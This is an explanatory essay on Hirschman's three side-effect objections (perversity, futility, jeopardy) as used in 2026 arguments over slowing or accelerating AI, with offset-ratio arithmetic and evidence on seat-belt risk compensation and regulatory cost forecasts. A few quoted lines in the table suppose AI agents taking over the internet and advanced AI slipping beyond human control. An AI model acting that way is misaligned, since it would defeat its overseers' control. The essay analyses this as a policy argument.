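# When Do AI Policies Backfire? Judging Side-Effect Objections to AI Safety Measures and to AI Acceleration

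## Three standard objections and their use in arguments about AI

People who raise a side-effect objection to a policy accept its aim but argue that its consequences will defeat or outweigh that aim. They can oppose a welfare programme, an emissions limit or a safety rule this way without defending poverty, pollution or dangerous machines. In disputes about AI, people raise such objections to regulation, public warnings and pauses (temporary halts to some defined part of AI development). They also raise them to acceleration, the deliberate speeding up of AI through investment, deregulation or competition with rivals.

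The usual classification comes from *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) by the economist Albert O. Hirschman, who began work on it in the mid-1980s, when American conservatives were arguing against the welfare state. Hirschman studied two centuries of opposition to equality before the law in the age of the French Revolution, universal suffrage, and the welfare state, and found that opponents kept making the same three claims. Perversity is the claim that a policy will backfire, worsening the problem it is meant to solve. Futility is the claim that it will make no real difference. Jeopardy is the claim that it will endanger something else of value, such as growth, liberty or a national lead.

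As an example of the perversity thesis, Hirschman quoted Charles Murray's attack on American welfare benefits: "We tried to provide for the poor and produced more poor instead." The legal scholar Justin Driver (2014), in *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia*, thinks this may be the most evocative version of the thesis anyone has written. Alexis de Tocqueville made a futility argument in his history of the French Revolution, which suggested that the Revolution had changed much less than it seemed to. Friedrich Hayek made a jeopardy argument when he held that freedom is in danger once a government has the exclusive power to provide certain services, because it will have to coerce individuals at its own discretion.

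Jeopardy arguments also include slippery slopes and objections that a reform would hold back technology. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Cass Sunstein, 2022) quotes the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who thought it lucky that crowds had gained power only after the great inventions. Le Bon wrote that if democracies had been as strong as they were in his day when mechanical looms, steam power and railways arrived, those inventions would have been impossible or would have required revolutions and massacres.

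Driver's study covers a case that Hirschman's book did not, the fight over the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and it illustrates the objections well. Title II of the Act stopped hotels, motels and restaurants from turning away black customers. Driver examined what its mainstream opponents said at the time and found that they mostly avoided open bigotry. Senator Barry Goldwater told the Senate that he opposed discrimination, but that enforcing Title II would take a federal police force "of mammoth proportions" and lead to a police state, which might destroy the freedom of the very people the law was meant to help. William Rehnquist, later a Supreme Court justice, fought a similar ordinance in Phoenix, partly by arguing that the insult to a black customer lay in the owner's state of mind, which no ordinance could reach.

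Robert Bork, then a law professor at Yale, made all three objections in one newspaper article. He argued that Title II would deprive Americans of their freedom, worsen relations between the races, and be impossible to enforce, with tens of thousands of businesses to watch in the South alone. Hirschman remarked that it is hard to argue that a reform will both do great damage to its own cause and have no effect. Bork got around this difficulty by arguing that an unenforced law would breed disrespect for law in general, which at least explains how an ineffective law could do harm.

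Bork and Rehnquist both renounced these positions at Senate confirmation hearings in the early 1970s, but as Driver points out, a lawyer who wanted the Senate's approval had to by then. The fact that the police state never came is better evidence against the positions.

Late in the book, Hirschman also criticized three progressive claims that he thought equally lazy: that all reforms support each other, so nobody ever has to choose between them; that inaction means disaster; and that history is on the progressives' side. He concluded that action and inaction both carry risks, and that a mature position means looking for both sets of risks, assessing them and guarding against them as far as possible. Nobody can know either set for certain, and he added a French saying that the worst does not always happen.

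### The same arguments in the dispute over AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to slow down together. He argued that the abilities of frontier models (those among the most capable in existence) were growing faster than safeguards (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed, and Elon Musk of xAI backed the direction. President Trump refused, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November Amodei and two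 founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked for binding limits. By then, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Members of the incoming Congress want legislation, but any bill has to survive a presidential veto (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). On 3 December Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that America "must win the global AI competition" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

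Each of Hirschman's three objections appears in arguments about AI. Two of the plainest examples come from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) appeals to past experience, and *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* (Schlott, 2026) makes its claim in the title.

| Direction | Form | Claim | Speaker and date | Source |
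|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against safety measures | Perversity | The rush to regulate AI may be the biggest AI risk | Rikki Schlott, 29 September 2026 | Schlott |
| Against safety measures | Futility | Halting AI is not an option | European governments, mid-September 2026 | Hsiao |
| Against safety measures | Jeopardy | Strong regulation will drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" | Donald Trump, mid-September 2026 | Garekar |
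| Against acceleration | Perversity | Even perfectly aligned AI, if far beyond our understanding, "may also be beyond our control" | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, 30 November 2026 | VandeHei and Allen |
| Against acceleration | Futility | "There is no path forward without regulation" | Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, week of 30 November 2026 | VandeHei and Allen |
| Against acceleration | Jeopardy | Capabilities are outrunning safeguards and governance | Dario Amodei, 12 September 2026 | White |
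| For acceleration | History is on our side | "We've found better solutions" to such concerns without shutting down innovation | Jennifer Huddleston, 14 September 2026 | Huddleston |
| For safety measures | Inaction means disaster | Within six to 12 months AI could direct swarms of agents able to take over the internet | Dario Amodei, 12 September 2026 | Garekar |
| For acceleration | All reforms support each other | Open models serve the freedom to innovate and can also help make AI safer | Jensen Huang, 3 December 2026 | Huang |

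Some of these fit their labels loosely. Altman and Brockman's warning counts as perversity only if the goal of going faster is to gain command of the technology, as Trump's slogan implies, because the winner of the race may then have a technology that nobody commands. If the goal is economic growth, the warning is a jeopardy claim about human control. Sunstein noticed the general problem that jeopardy starts to look like perversity when a policy's goal is described abstractly enough.

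The charge of "regulatory capture" has the same ambiguity. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, says that Amodei wants rules that giants can afford and start-ups cannot. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fears that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the leading companies. That result would be perverse for someone who wants regulation to curb those companies, but someone who wants it to prevent catastrophes could see the harm to competition as a side effect, perhaps an acceptable one. A stricter example of perversity is Nora Belrose's 2023 argument that a pause would itself make AI less safe. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes a jeopardy objection in its title, that a slowdown would hand China the lead.

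The futility entries need the most care, because "this would not help" is easy to confuse with "this will not happen". When European governments say that halting AI is not an option, they may mean that nobody could do it, or that they would not want to. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, argues that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. That is a political forecast, and it leaves open what a pause would achieve if governments imposed one. Amodei does make a futility claim about restraint when he says that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough, but he uses it to argue for a larger measure.

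Some of what Trump said doesn't fit Hirschman's scheme, in which objectors accept that there is a problem but criticize the remedy. When Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and insisted that robots will not take over the world, he was denying that the problem exists.

Different camps now use the progressive claims as well. Huddleston's appeal to solutions already found is a version of "history is on our side", used to argue for leaving innovation alone. It is milder than the version Hirschman had in mind because it rests on a track record and doesn't promise that progress is inevitable. Londono thinks light rules can address the core concerns "without sacrificing AI innovation", which is the kind of comfortable thought Hirschman distrusted in reformers. Both camps use "inaction means disaster". Amodei fears what AI agents will do if the race goes on, while Huang says that winning the race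 is imperative for national security.

This mixing arises because it is hard to say who in AI policy is defending an existing order against a reform, as Hirschman's reactionaries were. In January 2025 Trump revoked his predecessor's directive on AI oversight, and six months later his administration issued an action plan for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. These policies have aims of their own, so one can ask whether they will backfire too. And when Congress does nothing, companies keep training models, so inaction in Washington can mean very rapid change everywhere else.

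### Does the label refute the argument?

Sunstein's article began a dispute over how useful Hirschman's categories are. It concerned nudges, which are reminders, labels, default settings and other devices that steer people while leaving them free to choose. Critics have raised all three objections to nudges, and Sunstein accepts that the evidence sometimes supports them. For example, he discusses automatic enrolment in American retirement plans. More people join, but if the default contribution is only 3 percent, some will save less than they would have chosen to on their own. Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes have argued that total savings can fall as a result. Whether or not they are right, they name a mechanism and a quantity that others can check. Sunstein says that critics of nudges often offer "evidence-free speculations" instead.

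Sunstein is particularly good on futility. Critics who call a measure futile usually mean that its effect is small compared with the problem, rather than that it has no effect. Suppose an anti-smoking measure prevents 1,000 of the roughly 480,000 early deaths that smoking causes each year in the United States. That is only about 0.2 percent of them, but at the roughly $10 million Sunstein assigns to each life, the measure is worth about $10 billion a year.

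Sunstein's main target was a paper by two behavioural scientists, Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, which argued that nudges achieve little and, worse, draw support away from the taxes and regulations that would work. Sunstein calls this the argument from distraction and adds it to Hirschman's list. It holds that modest Reform A uses up the attention that transformative Reform B needed. He says this might be true in a given case, but A might also clear the way for B. Nobody can run a controlled trial to find out, because history runs only once. But he points out that the United States passed far-reaching climate legislation in 2022, when many climate nudges were already in place.

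Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, replied that Sunstein had their argument backwards, because Hirschman wrote about powerful interests resisting systemic change, whereas Chater and Loewenstein want it. On the main point, they write that saying that a solution backfires "is not reactionary when it is true", and that their doubts about nudges come from pooled analyses of trials. They add that Richard Thaler, Sunstein's co-author on nudges, had told them in debate that American politics is too broken for large reforms, which is a futility argument against their position. They also propose a fourth strategy, blaming the individual, in which a company shifts attention from the system to its customers. One of their cases is British Petroleum's promotion of the personal carbon footprint.

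Chater and Loewenstein have the stronger argument about the label "reactionary". Whether it fits them depends on which reform one has in mind, and the answer has no bearing on whether nudges crowd out taxes. Sunstein is stronger on the evidence for crowding out. One of the studies Chater and Loewenstein rely on found that people favoured a carbon tax less when a nudge was also on offer, but that survey result does not come close to showing that any country gave up a carbon tax because a nudge was available. This disagreement over the evidence would remain even if neither side used Hirschman's vocabulary.

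Hirschman conceded that repeated use of an argument "is no proof, to be sure, that it is wrong" in a particular case. He hoped only to create a presumption against the three claims by showing how routinely people make them. Even that presumption is weaker than it looks, because objections to the reforms in his book were bound to look bad in hindsight. Most readers now take those reforms for granted, as they do the Civil Rights Act, which is Driver's example. To learn how often perversity claims come true, one would also have to count the reforms that failed and the ones that legislators dropped after hearing the objections.

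Driver's examples show that the form of an argument reveals little about whether it is right. He found that liberal law professors make the same arguments about the Supreme Court. Sunstein, one of his leading examples, wrote in 1991 that judges who take up a cause may well undermine it. Another, the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, argued that *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, achieved almost nothing in the South by itself. This has the same form as Rehnquist's argument about Phoenix, that the law cannot change what it is meant to change. But Rosenberg had evidence that ten years after the ruling, only 1.2 percent of black schoolchildren in the South attended school with white children. On his account, real desegregation began only after Congress passed new laws in 1964 and 1965. One of them was the Civil Rights Act, and its opponents had made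 the same kind of objection, calling it unenforceable.

Companies' motives for supporting a regulation don't settle whether it is good either. Sacks sees the big companies' support for regulation as a sign that the rules would serve those companies. VandeHei and Allen draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that businesses so rarely beg for limits that "maybe we should believe them". Sunstein warns against inferring that a reform is good or bad from whether companies like it.

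A serious objection comes with evidence about the policy in question, unlike a stock objection, which would fit almost any proposal. American politicians seem to use stock objections more than they once did. In *From Invisible Hands to Perversity*, Faust (2025) searched the records of Congress for the phrase "unintended consequences", which she regards as the modern form of the perversity thesis. It appeared fewer than a hundred times per Congress up to the 1990s and more than a thousand times in each of the two Congresses between 2007 and 2010. Both parties used it, against almost every type of bill. Faust says the value of such arguments, which she does not conclude are false, depends largely on whether the critic can make a specific case, with evidence, about a particular policy.

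By that standard much of the table is weak. "Oblivion and bankruptcy" could be said of any rule on any industry, and Schlott's title would work with almost any technology in place of AI. Suleyman's sentence is just as general. Sacks's complaint about cost is better. He says assessments and audits are fixed costs that a big laboratory selling a single model family can absorb, but that businesses running many small custom models could not. Anyone who knows the price of an audit and the model size at which the rule begins to apply can test that claim. Amodei's warning about the internet is the only entry with a deadline, somewhere between March and September 2027, though he says only that it could happen by then.

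## When a side effect is large enough to reverse a policy

Most policies have some side effect that adds to the harm they were meant to reduce, so judging a policy requires knowing how large that effect is. The offset ratio, r, is the harm that the side effects add divided by the harm of the same kind that the policy directly removes. If a policy directly removes an amount of harm D, its net gain is D − rD, or D(1 − r). A rule that prevents 100 deaths and causes 30 has an offset ratio of 0.3 and saves 70 people on balance.

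A policy is perverse only if r is above 1. Showing that a side effect exists establishes only that r is above zero. A policy can be futile in two ways. D may be near zero because people ignore the rule or would have behaved the same way without it, or r may be near 1 because a side effect cancels the rule's benefit. Anyone hoping to repair the policy needs to know which, because removing the side effect recovers a benefit only in the second case.

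A jeopardy objection concerns a different good, so r doesn't include it, and the objector has to supply an exchange rate between the two goods. Suppose a rule saves 70 lives and costs $500 million in lost growth. At the $10 million per life that Sunstein used for smoking, the lives are worth $700 million and the rule passes, but at $5 million they are worth $350 million and it fails. People can reasonably disagree about the figure, but without one, the objection that a rule threatens growth doesn't show whether the rule is worth having. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policies on five goals, including national security, civil rights and economic resilience, and makes its weights visible so users can compare them with their own. The tool measures what a policy emphasizes, though, and doesn't supply D or r.

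In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener call the harm a policy is meant to reduce the target risk and the harm it causes the countervailing risk. They sort cases by whether the two harms are of the same type and fall on the same people. If seat belts made drivers crash more and die in those crashes, that would be a risk offset, because the same people would suffer the same type of harm. If the extra crashes killed pedestrians, it would be a risk transfer. A new type of harm is a risk substitution if it falls on the same people and a risk transformation if it falls on others. Offsets and transfers both count towards r, but a transfer also raises a question of fairness, which r doesn't measure. A rule that saves 100 drivers but kills 60 pedestrians has an offset ratio of 0.6, so it saves lives on net, but pedestrians would still have grounds to object.

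### A policy that might backfire

Usually nobody knows r in advance. Suppose a policy directly removes 100 harms, and there is an 80 percent chance that r is 0.3 and a 20 percent chance that it is 2. If r is 0.3, the policy removes 70 harms on balance, and if r is 2, it adds 100. The expected value of r is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.64, so the policy removes 36 harms on average, despite the 20 percent chance that it backfires. It would do harm on average if the chance of backfire were above about 41 percent, or if that chance stayed at 20 percent but r in the bad case were above 3.8.

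D and r may be correlated. Suppose weak enforcement would remove 50 harms with an r of 0.2, strict enforcement would remove 200 with an r of 1.2, and the two are equally likely. Using the average D and the average r gives a net reduction of 37.5 harms. The actual average is zero, because the policy prevents a net 40 harms under weak enforcement and adds a net 40 under strict enforcement. If a rule is most likely to backfire when D is largest, using the average r will overstate its benefit.

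A risk-averse judge might refuse even the policy that removes 36 harms on average. That average is an expected 56 harms prevented minus an expected 20 caused, so a judge who gives a harm caused more than 2.8 times the weight of a harm prevented will refuse. Such a weighting can be reasonable, since the extra harms may be irreversible or push the total past what hospitals or courts can handle. But risk aversion doesn't automatically favour doing nothing, because the 100 harms happen if the judge refuses. If they might turn out to be 1,000, and the policy works best in that case, a cautious judge has more reason to want it.

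Being able to stop early also helps a lot. If officials could spot the backfire after a tenth of its damage and withdraw the rule, the bad case would cause 10 harms rather than 100, and the average gain would rise from 36 to 54. But they would have to be willing to withdraw it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, warns that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to change than people expect.

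Winter and Bullock use expected-value reasoning to argue that governments should spend heavily on the expertise and legal powers needed to regulate very advanced AI. They argue that the stakes justify the spending even if there is a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. This reasoning works as long as waste is the worst that can happen. If a measure has a 5 percent chance of helping and a 6 percent chance of doing an equal amount of harm, the same high stakes are a reason not to adopt it. Winter and Bullock do tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures, and their argument depends more on that warning than on the 95 percent figure.

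### Safer cars and riskier drivers

Car safety rules are a good test of this arithmetic, because researchers have tried to measure the offset for half a century. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the American government in the mid to late 1960s mandated seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, windshields that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 percent higher without such devices.

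In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that those studies had ignored how drivers respond to seat belts. Drivers weigh getting somewhere quickly against the chance of a crash and the harm it would do. A belt reduces that harm for the wearer, who then has less reason to drive slowly or carefully. Researchers call this response risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

To measure it, Peltzman had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. He fitted a statistical model to road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers, and projected it over the first years of regulation. Actual deaths were close to the projection. The rules appeared to have saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. He considered the offset virtually complete, which means an r of about 1. His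 most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". This was a futility claim, although people now often cite Peltzman for the idea that safety rules backfire. In a more guarded monograph of the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) found the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

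Peltzman's conclusion depended on his projection, which critics challenged. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to predict anything. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman had grouped different deaths and to some of his proxy measures. After allowing for the separate involvement of cars and motorcycles and dropping those proxies, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths and left pedestrian deaths unchanged. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering effects appeared to "swamp" it. (Graham later wrote *Risk versus Risk*.) Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today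 to redo it. In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he adds that his critics dispute the size of drivers' response but accept the basic theory.

Seat-belt laws allowed a much better test, because American states adopted them at different times, starting in December 1984. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data from every state for 1983 to 1997 and looked separately at deaths among car occupants and deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts don't protect people outside the car, so if belted drivers are more reckless, deaths in the second group should rise.

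Outsiders died at higher rates where more drivers wore belts. This fits Peltzman's theory, but people also buckle up more when driving is dangerous, which produces the same pattern without any recklessness. Once Cohen and Einav allowed for permanent differences between states, the relationship disappeared or reversed. They then used only the variation in belt wearing that came from the laws, and found that wearing belts reduced deaths among occupants and had no significant effect on outsiders. They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the federal government's figure of 5,536. If riskier driving explained the whole gap, r would be between about 0.46 and 0.73, but the official figure may have been too high.

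Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended them to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. The estimates for weaker laws, which apply only when police have stopped the driver for something else, depended on the statistical method. Most tests showed no effect on people outside the car. But when Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, upgrading from a weak law to a strong one was associated with more deaths outside the car in three of four versions of the analysis, which is some evidence that r is above zero.

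It would take a very large rise in outsider deaths to get from there to an r of 1. In the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 outsiders died each year. The fall in occupant deaths already accounts for any extra crashes that belted occupants suffered, so the rest of the offset has to come from outsiders. A 5 percent fall in occupant deaths is 1,750 fewer deaths a year. Outsider deaths would have to rise by 35 percent to cancel that, and by 63 percent to cancel a 9 percent fall. When Anderson and colleagues tracked outsider deaths year by year after a strong law, they found small decreases, none of them statistically significant.

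*Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* observed drivers in Newfoundland when it brought in a belt law and compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia, where belt use did not change. The only difference it found was that Newfoundlanders became slower relative to Nova Scotians on four-lane expressways. *Risk compensation or risk reduction?* (2007) found that American belt laws also made people outside cars safer. If that is right, r for belt laws is below zero.

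In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) point out that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent according to crash tests and police reports, but by only about 10 percent according to studies of whole states. They attribute this gap to bias in crash-based methods, which leave out drivers' behaviour and everyone who never crashed. But much of the gap arises because a belt law changes what only some people do. In Cohen and Einav's data, belt use averaged 31 percent before the laws, and strong laws raised it by about 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45 percent and the new wearers are typical drivers, total occupant deaths should fall by about 11.5 percent with no change in driving. Anderson and colleagues found a fall of 5 to 9 percent, which implies an r of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. That range assumes riskier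 driving explains the whole shortfall, but some of it may arise because safer drivers were the first to comply.

The offset may be larger for other devices. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. The data covered just over 1,300 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, according to HealthDay's *Car Safety Improvements May Not Be Working* (2006). Serious injuries are rare, so a sample that small could easily miss a real benefit.

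Racing drivers have about as strong an incentive as anyone to use up a safety margin. Jayski's *Study* (2007) describes research on NASCAR, the American stock-car series, which found that drivers took more risks in safer cars and had more accidents, but total injuries still fell. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, also found more accidents after a major NASCAR safety rule. They found a greater risk to spectators and pit crews too, which is a risk transfer in Graham and Wiener's sense. So even for racing drivers, the evidence on injuries suggests that r is below 1.

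### Questions to ask of an objection

Peltzman turned out to be wrong about the size of the offset, at least for belts, but his objection was a good one. It named a mechanism and a quantity, and it implied something that other people could go and count. The same questions apply to any side-effect objection, whether to a safety measure or to acceleration:

1. What is the mechanism, and how large is its effect?
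2. What would have happened without the policy?
3. Would the same reasoning condemn the opposite policy?
4. Has the objector counted side benefits as well as side harms?
5. Could a different design remove the side effect?
6. What observation would show that the objection is wrong?

The size of a side effect has to be judged relative to D. If a rule drives dangerous work abroad, for example, r depends on how much of the work moves and how much more harm it does there.

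Whether a policy looks like a success or a failure can depend on the counterfactual. American road deaths fell by 16.2 percent between 1979 and 2002, which looks like progress if the alternative was no change. Over the same years, according to figures on the website Science Serving Society, they fell by 46.0 percent in Britain, 49.9 percent in Canada and 51.1 percent in Australia. Anyone who uses those countries as the counterfactual will conclude that something went wrong in the United States. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, instead starts from actual deaths and uses published estimates of each safety device's effectiveness to calculate how many people would have died in cars without any of the devices. Such estimates usually come from crash records, which, as Maheshri and Winston point out, cannot on their own show whether a device changed the number of crashes. Maheshri and Winston's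 own counterfactual is also open to argument. They note that belt use rose from about 70 to 92 percent between 2000 and 2023 while deaths fell by only about 2 percent, but they admit that this comparison doesn't hold other influences constant.

People tend to forget side benefits. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), by the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz, argued that analysts in Graham and Wiener's tradition looked for the harms that regulation might cause and neglected the unintended good it might do, which tilted the analysis against regulating. When the United States cut the lead in petrol, for instance, it reduced lead poisoning, and because leaded fuel ruins catalytic converters, it also reduced other exhaust pollution. If side benefits come to b times D, the net gain is D(1 − r + b), and a policy backfires only when r is greater than 1 + b. In the earlier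 example, with an expected r of 0.64, a b of 0.2 would raise the average gain from 36 harms removed to 56.

The complaint applies both to objections to AI safety measures and to objections to faster AI. Someone listing the dangers of faster AI should also count its possible benefits. Winter and Bullock suggest that a wealthier society with more intelligence may be better able to avert a pandemic or a nuclear war. If risk compensation gets drivers to work sooner, the time they save is also a benefit, but comparing it with changes in safety requires a common measure.

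When a policy has a bad side effect, redesigning it is often better than abandoning it. Early American airbags inflated hard enough to kill some children and small adults, so from 1997 the government let manufacturers make them less forceful. Graham and Wiener use the term "risk-superior move" for a change that lowers the overall risk instead of just trading one risk for another. Winter and Bullock claim to have found one for AI. Governments would avoid heavy rules for now and build up the staff, information and legal authority to act later, which they think would cost the industry almost nothing. This approach probably would remove most of the jeopardy to innovation. But information and authority prevent little harm until governments use them, so D stays small in the meantime, and anyone who expects the danger soon will find that a poor trade.

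Objectors who can't say what would count against their objection usually haven't worked out what it predicts. Peltzman's theory implied more deaths among pedestrians and other people outside the car. Researchers found no consistent rise, which was evidence against a large offset. But the claim that "this rule will have unintended consequences" is consistent with almost any outcome.

### The reversal test

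The question about the opposite policy comes from *The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Some people oppose raising human intelligence by medical means because they think the overall consequences would be bad. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering it would be good. Few will say yes. But someone who thinks that both more and less would be worse is claiming that the present level is the best available, or close to it, which would be quite a coincidence. Unless they can explain the coincidence, there is reason to suspect that they simply prefer things as they are.

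Bostrom and Ord discuss several such explanations. Evolution may have tuned the quantity, people may have adapted to its present level, or the change itself may be difficult or risky even if the new level would be better. To deal with this last possibility, they add a second test. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and doctors can give a lasting treatment that exactly makes up for it. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the chemical clears, and intelligence is about to rise above its old level. Anyone who would not act to stop the rise has accepted the higher level, and can now object to it only by pointing to the difficulty or risk of the change.

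Risk compensation also implies that making cars more dangerous would make drivers more careful. The economist Gordon Tullock is known for suggesting a spike on the steering wheel, pointed at the driver's chest. Hardly anyone wants one, which suggests that few people believe r is above 1 when their own safety is at stake. This doesn't refute Peltzman, who says he never told people not to wear seat belts.

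Applied to AI, the test is a problem for people who think that any attempt to slow development would backfire and that speeding it up would be reckless too. They need to explain why the present pace is about right, since it resulted from investment, chip supply and rivalry between companies, and nobody chose it for its safety. People who want either a slowdown or acceleration and oppose the other pass the test easily, but they still need evidence about D and r to show that the policy they favour is right.

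### Can a policy be both futile and perverse?

Hirschman pointed out that futility and perversity conflict. In terms of the offset ratio, futility means r is near 1 and perversity means r is well above 1, so a policy cannot have both effects on the same harm.

An objector can avoid the contradiction by offering the two claims as alternatives, saying that the policy will probably have no net effect but will do harm if it has one. If r has a 70 percent chance of being 1 and a 30 percent chance of being 2, a policy with a D of 100 adds 30 harms on average. The objector would still need to defend leaving out the possibility that r is below 1, which is where most of the estimates for seat belts fall.

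The claims can also both hold when the side effect doesn't depend on the policy working. A rule that removes one harm and causes five through paperwork or resentment has an r of 5, even though D is close to zero. Bork's argument about disrespect for an unenforced law is an example. Risk compensation does depend on the policy working, because drivers cannot compensate for belts they don't wear. Someone therefore cannot consistently claim both that drivers will ignore a belt law and that it will make them reckless.

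Futility and jeopardy objections can contradict each other in the same way. A critic of an AI pause may say both that nobody would obey it and that it would give China the lead. If nobody obeyed, the pause would not change who leads. The critic may mean that American companies would stop and Chinese ones would not, which is consistent. But then the pause would slow some of the most capable developers in the world, and the question is how much harm that would remove and how much it would add.

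## What followed past predictions that regulation would do harm

Opponents of a proposed rule often predict that it will cost far more than officials admit, or that it will ruin an industry. These jeopardy objections are easier to check than most, because researchers can later add up what companies spent. Surprisingly few have done so. Agencies rarely have to revisit their own forecasts, and the results could embarrass them, so outside economists have done most of the checking.

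### Forecast and actual costs

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared regulators' forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of what happened. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. For the rest, it was either accurate to within roughly 25 percent or impossible to judge.

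Most of the rules came from two federal agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Their forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and the errors were about as likely to be too low as too high. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules removed less of the hazard than planned. Suppose an agency expects companies to remove 100 tons of pollution at $1,000 a ton, but they remove only 60 tons at that price. The rule then costs 40 percent less than forecast, but it also removes 40 percent less pollution. However, the agencies consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits.

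The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) looked more closely at eight OSHA rules. The office, which advised Congress, compared each forecast with what the affected companies did and spent. Five of the rules tightened limits on hazardous substances:

| Substance, industry and year | Forecast cost | Actual cost | What companies did |
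|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, plastics, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Mostly what OSHA expected, plus a new production process |
| Cotton dust, textile mills, 1978 | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Modernized to meet foreign competition, which also cut dust |
| Lead, recycling smelters, 1978 | About $150 million of investment | At most $20 million by 1994 | Relied on respirators and hygiene |
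| Ethylene oxide, hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more | Often cut exposure further than the rule required |
| Formaldehyde, metal foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year | Bought low-formaldehyde resins instead of ventilation |

Formaldehyde is a better example of a real saving than the smelters. The smelters' apparent saving is the largest in the table, but in 1994 the air in most of them still contained more lead than even the old limit allowed.

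Two of the other three rules loosened earlier restrictions, and the benefits OSHA expected from them mostly failed to appear, so forecasts of what deregulation will achieve need checking too. One rule let factories use a sensor to trigger power presses, a practice that had raised productivity in Western Europe. Hardly any American factory adopted it, because the rule also required an outside organization to certify each press.

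Later reviews have found less support for the idea that regulators exaggerate costs. The Office of Management and Budget's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* covered 47 rules and found that agencies had overestimated the costs of 16, underestimated 12 and got 12 about right. Four of the 16 overestimates came from a single study of energy standards for household appliances, and without that study there are 12 overestimates and 12 underestimates. The errors on benefits were much more one-sided, with 19 overestimates and two underestimates. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, complained that the draft report misrepresented the research.

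Part of this dispute is about what to count, and the cost estimate for the lead rule can defensibly be classed as either too high or too low. Harrington and colleagues recorded it as an overestimate because the smelters spent so little, while the Office of Management and Budget recorded it as an underestimate because the engineering controls OSHA had in mind turned out not to be feasible.

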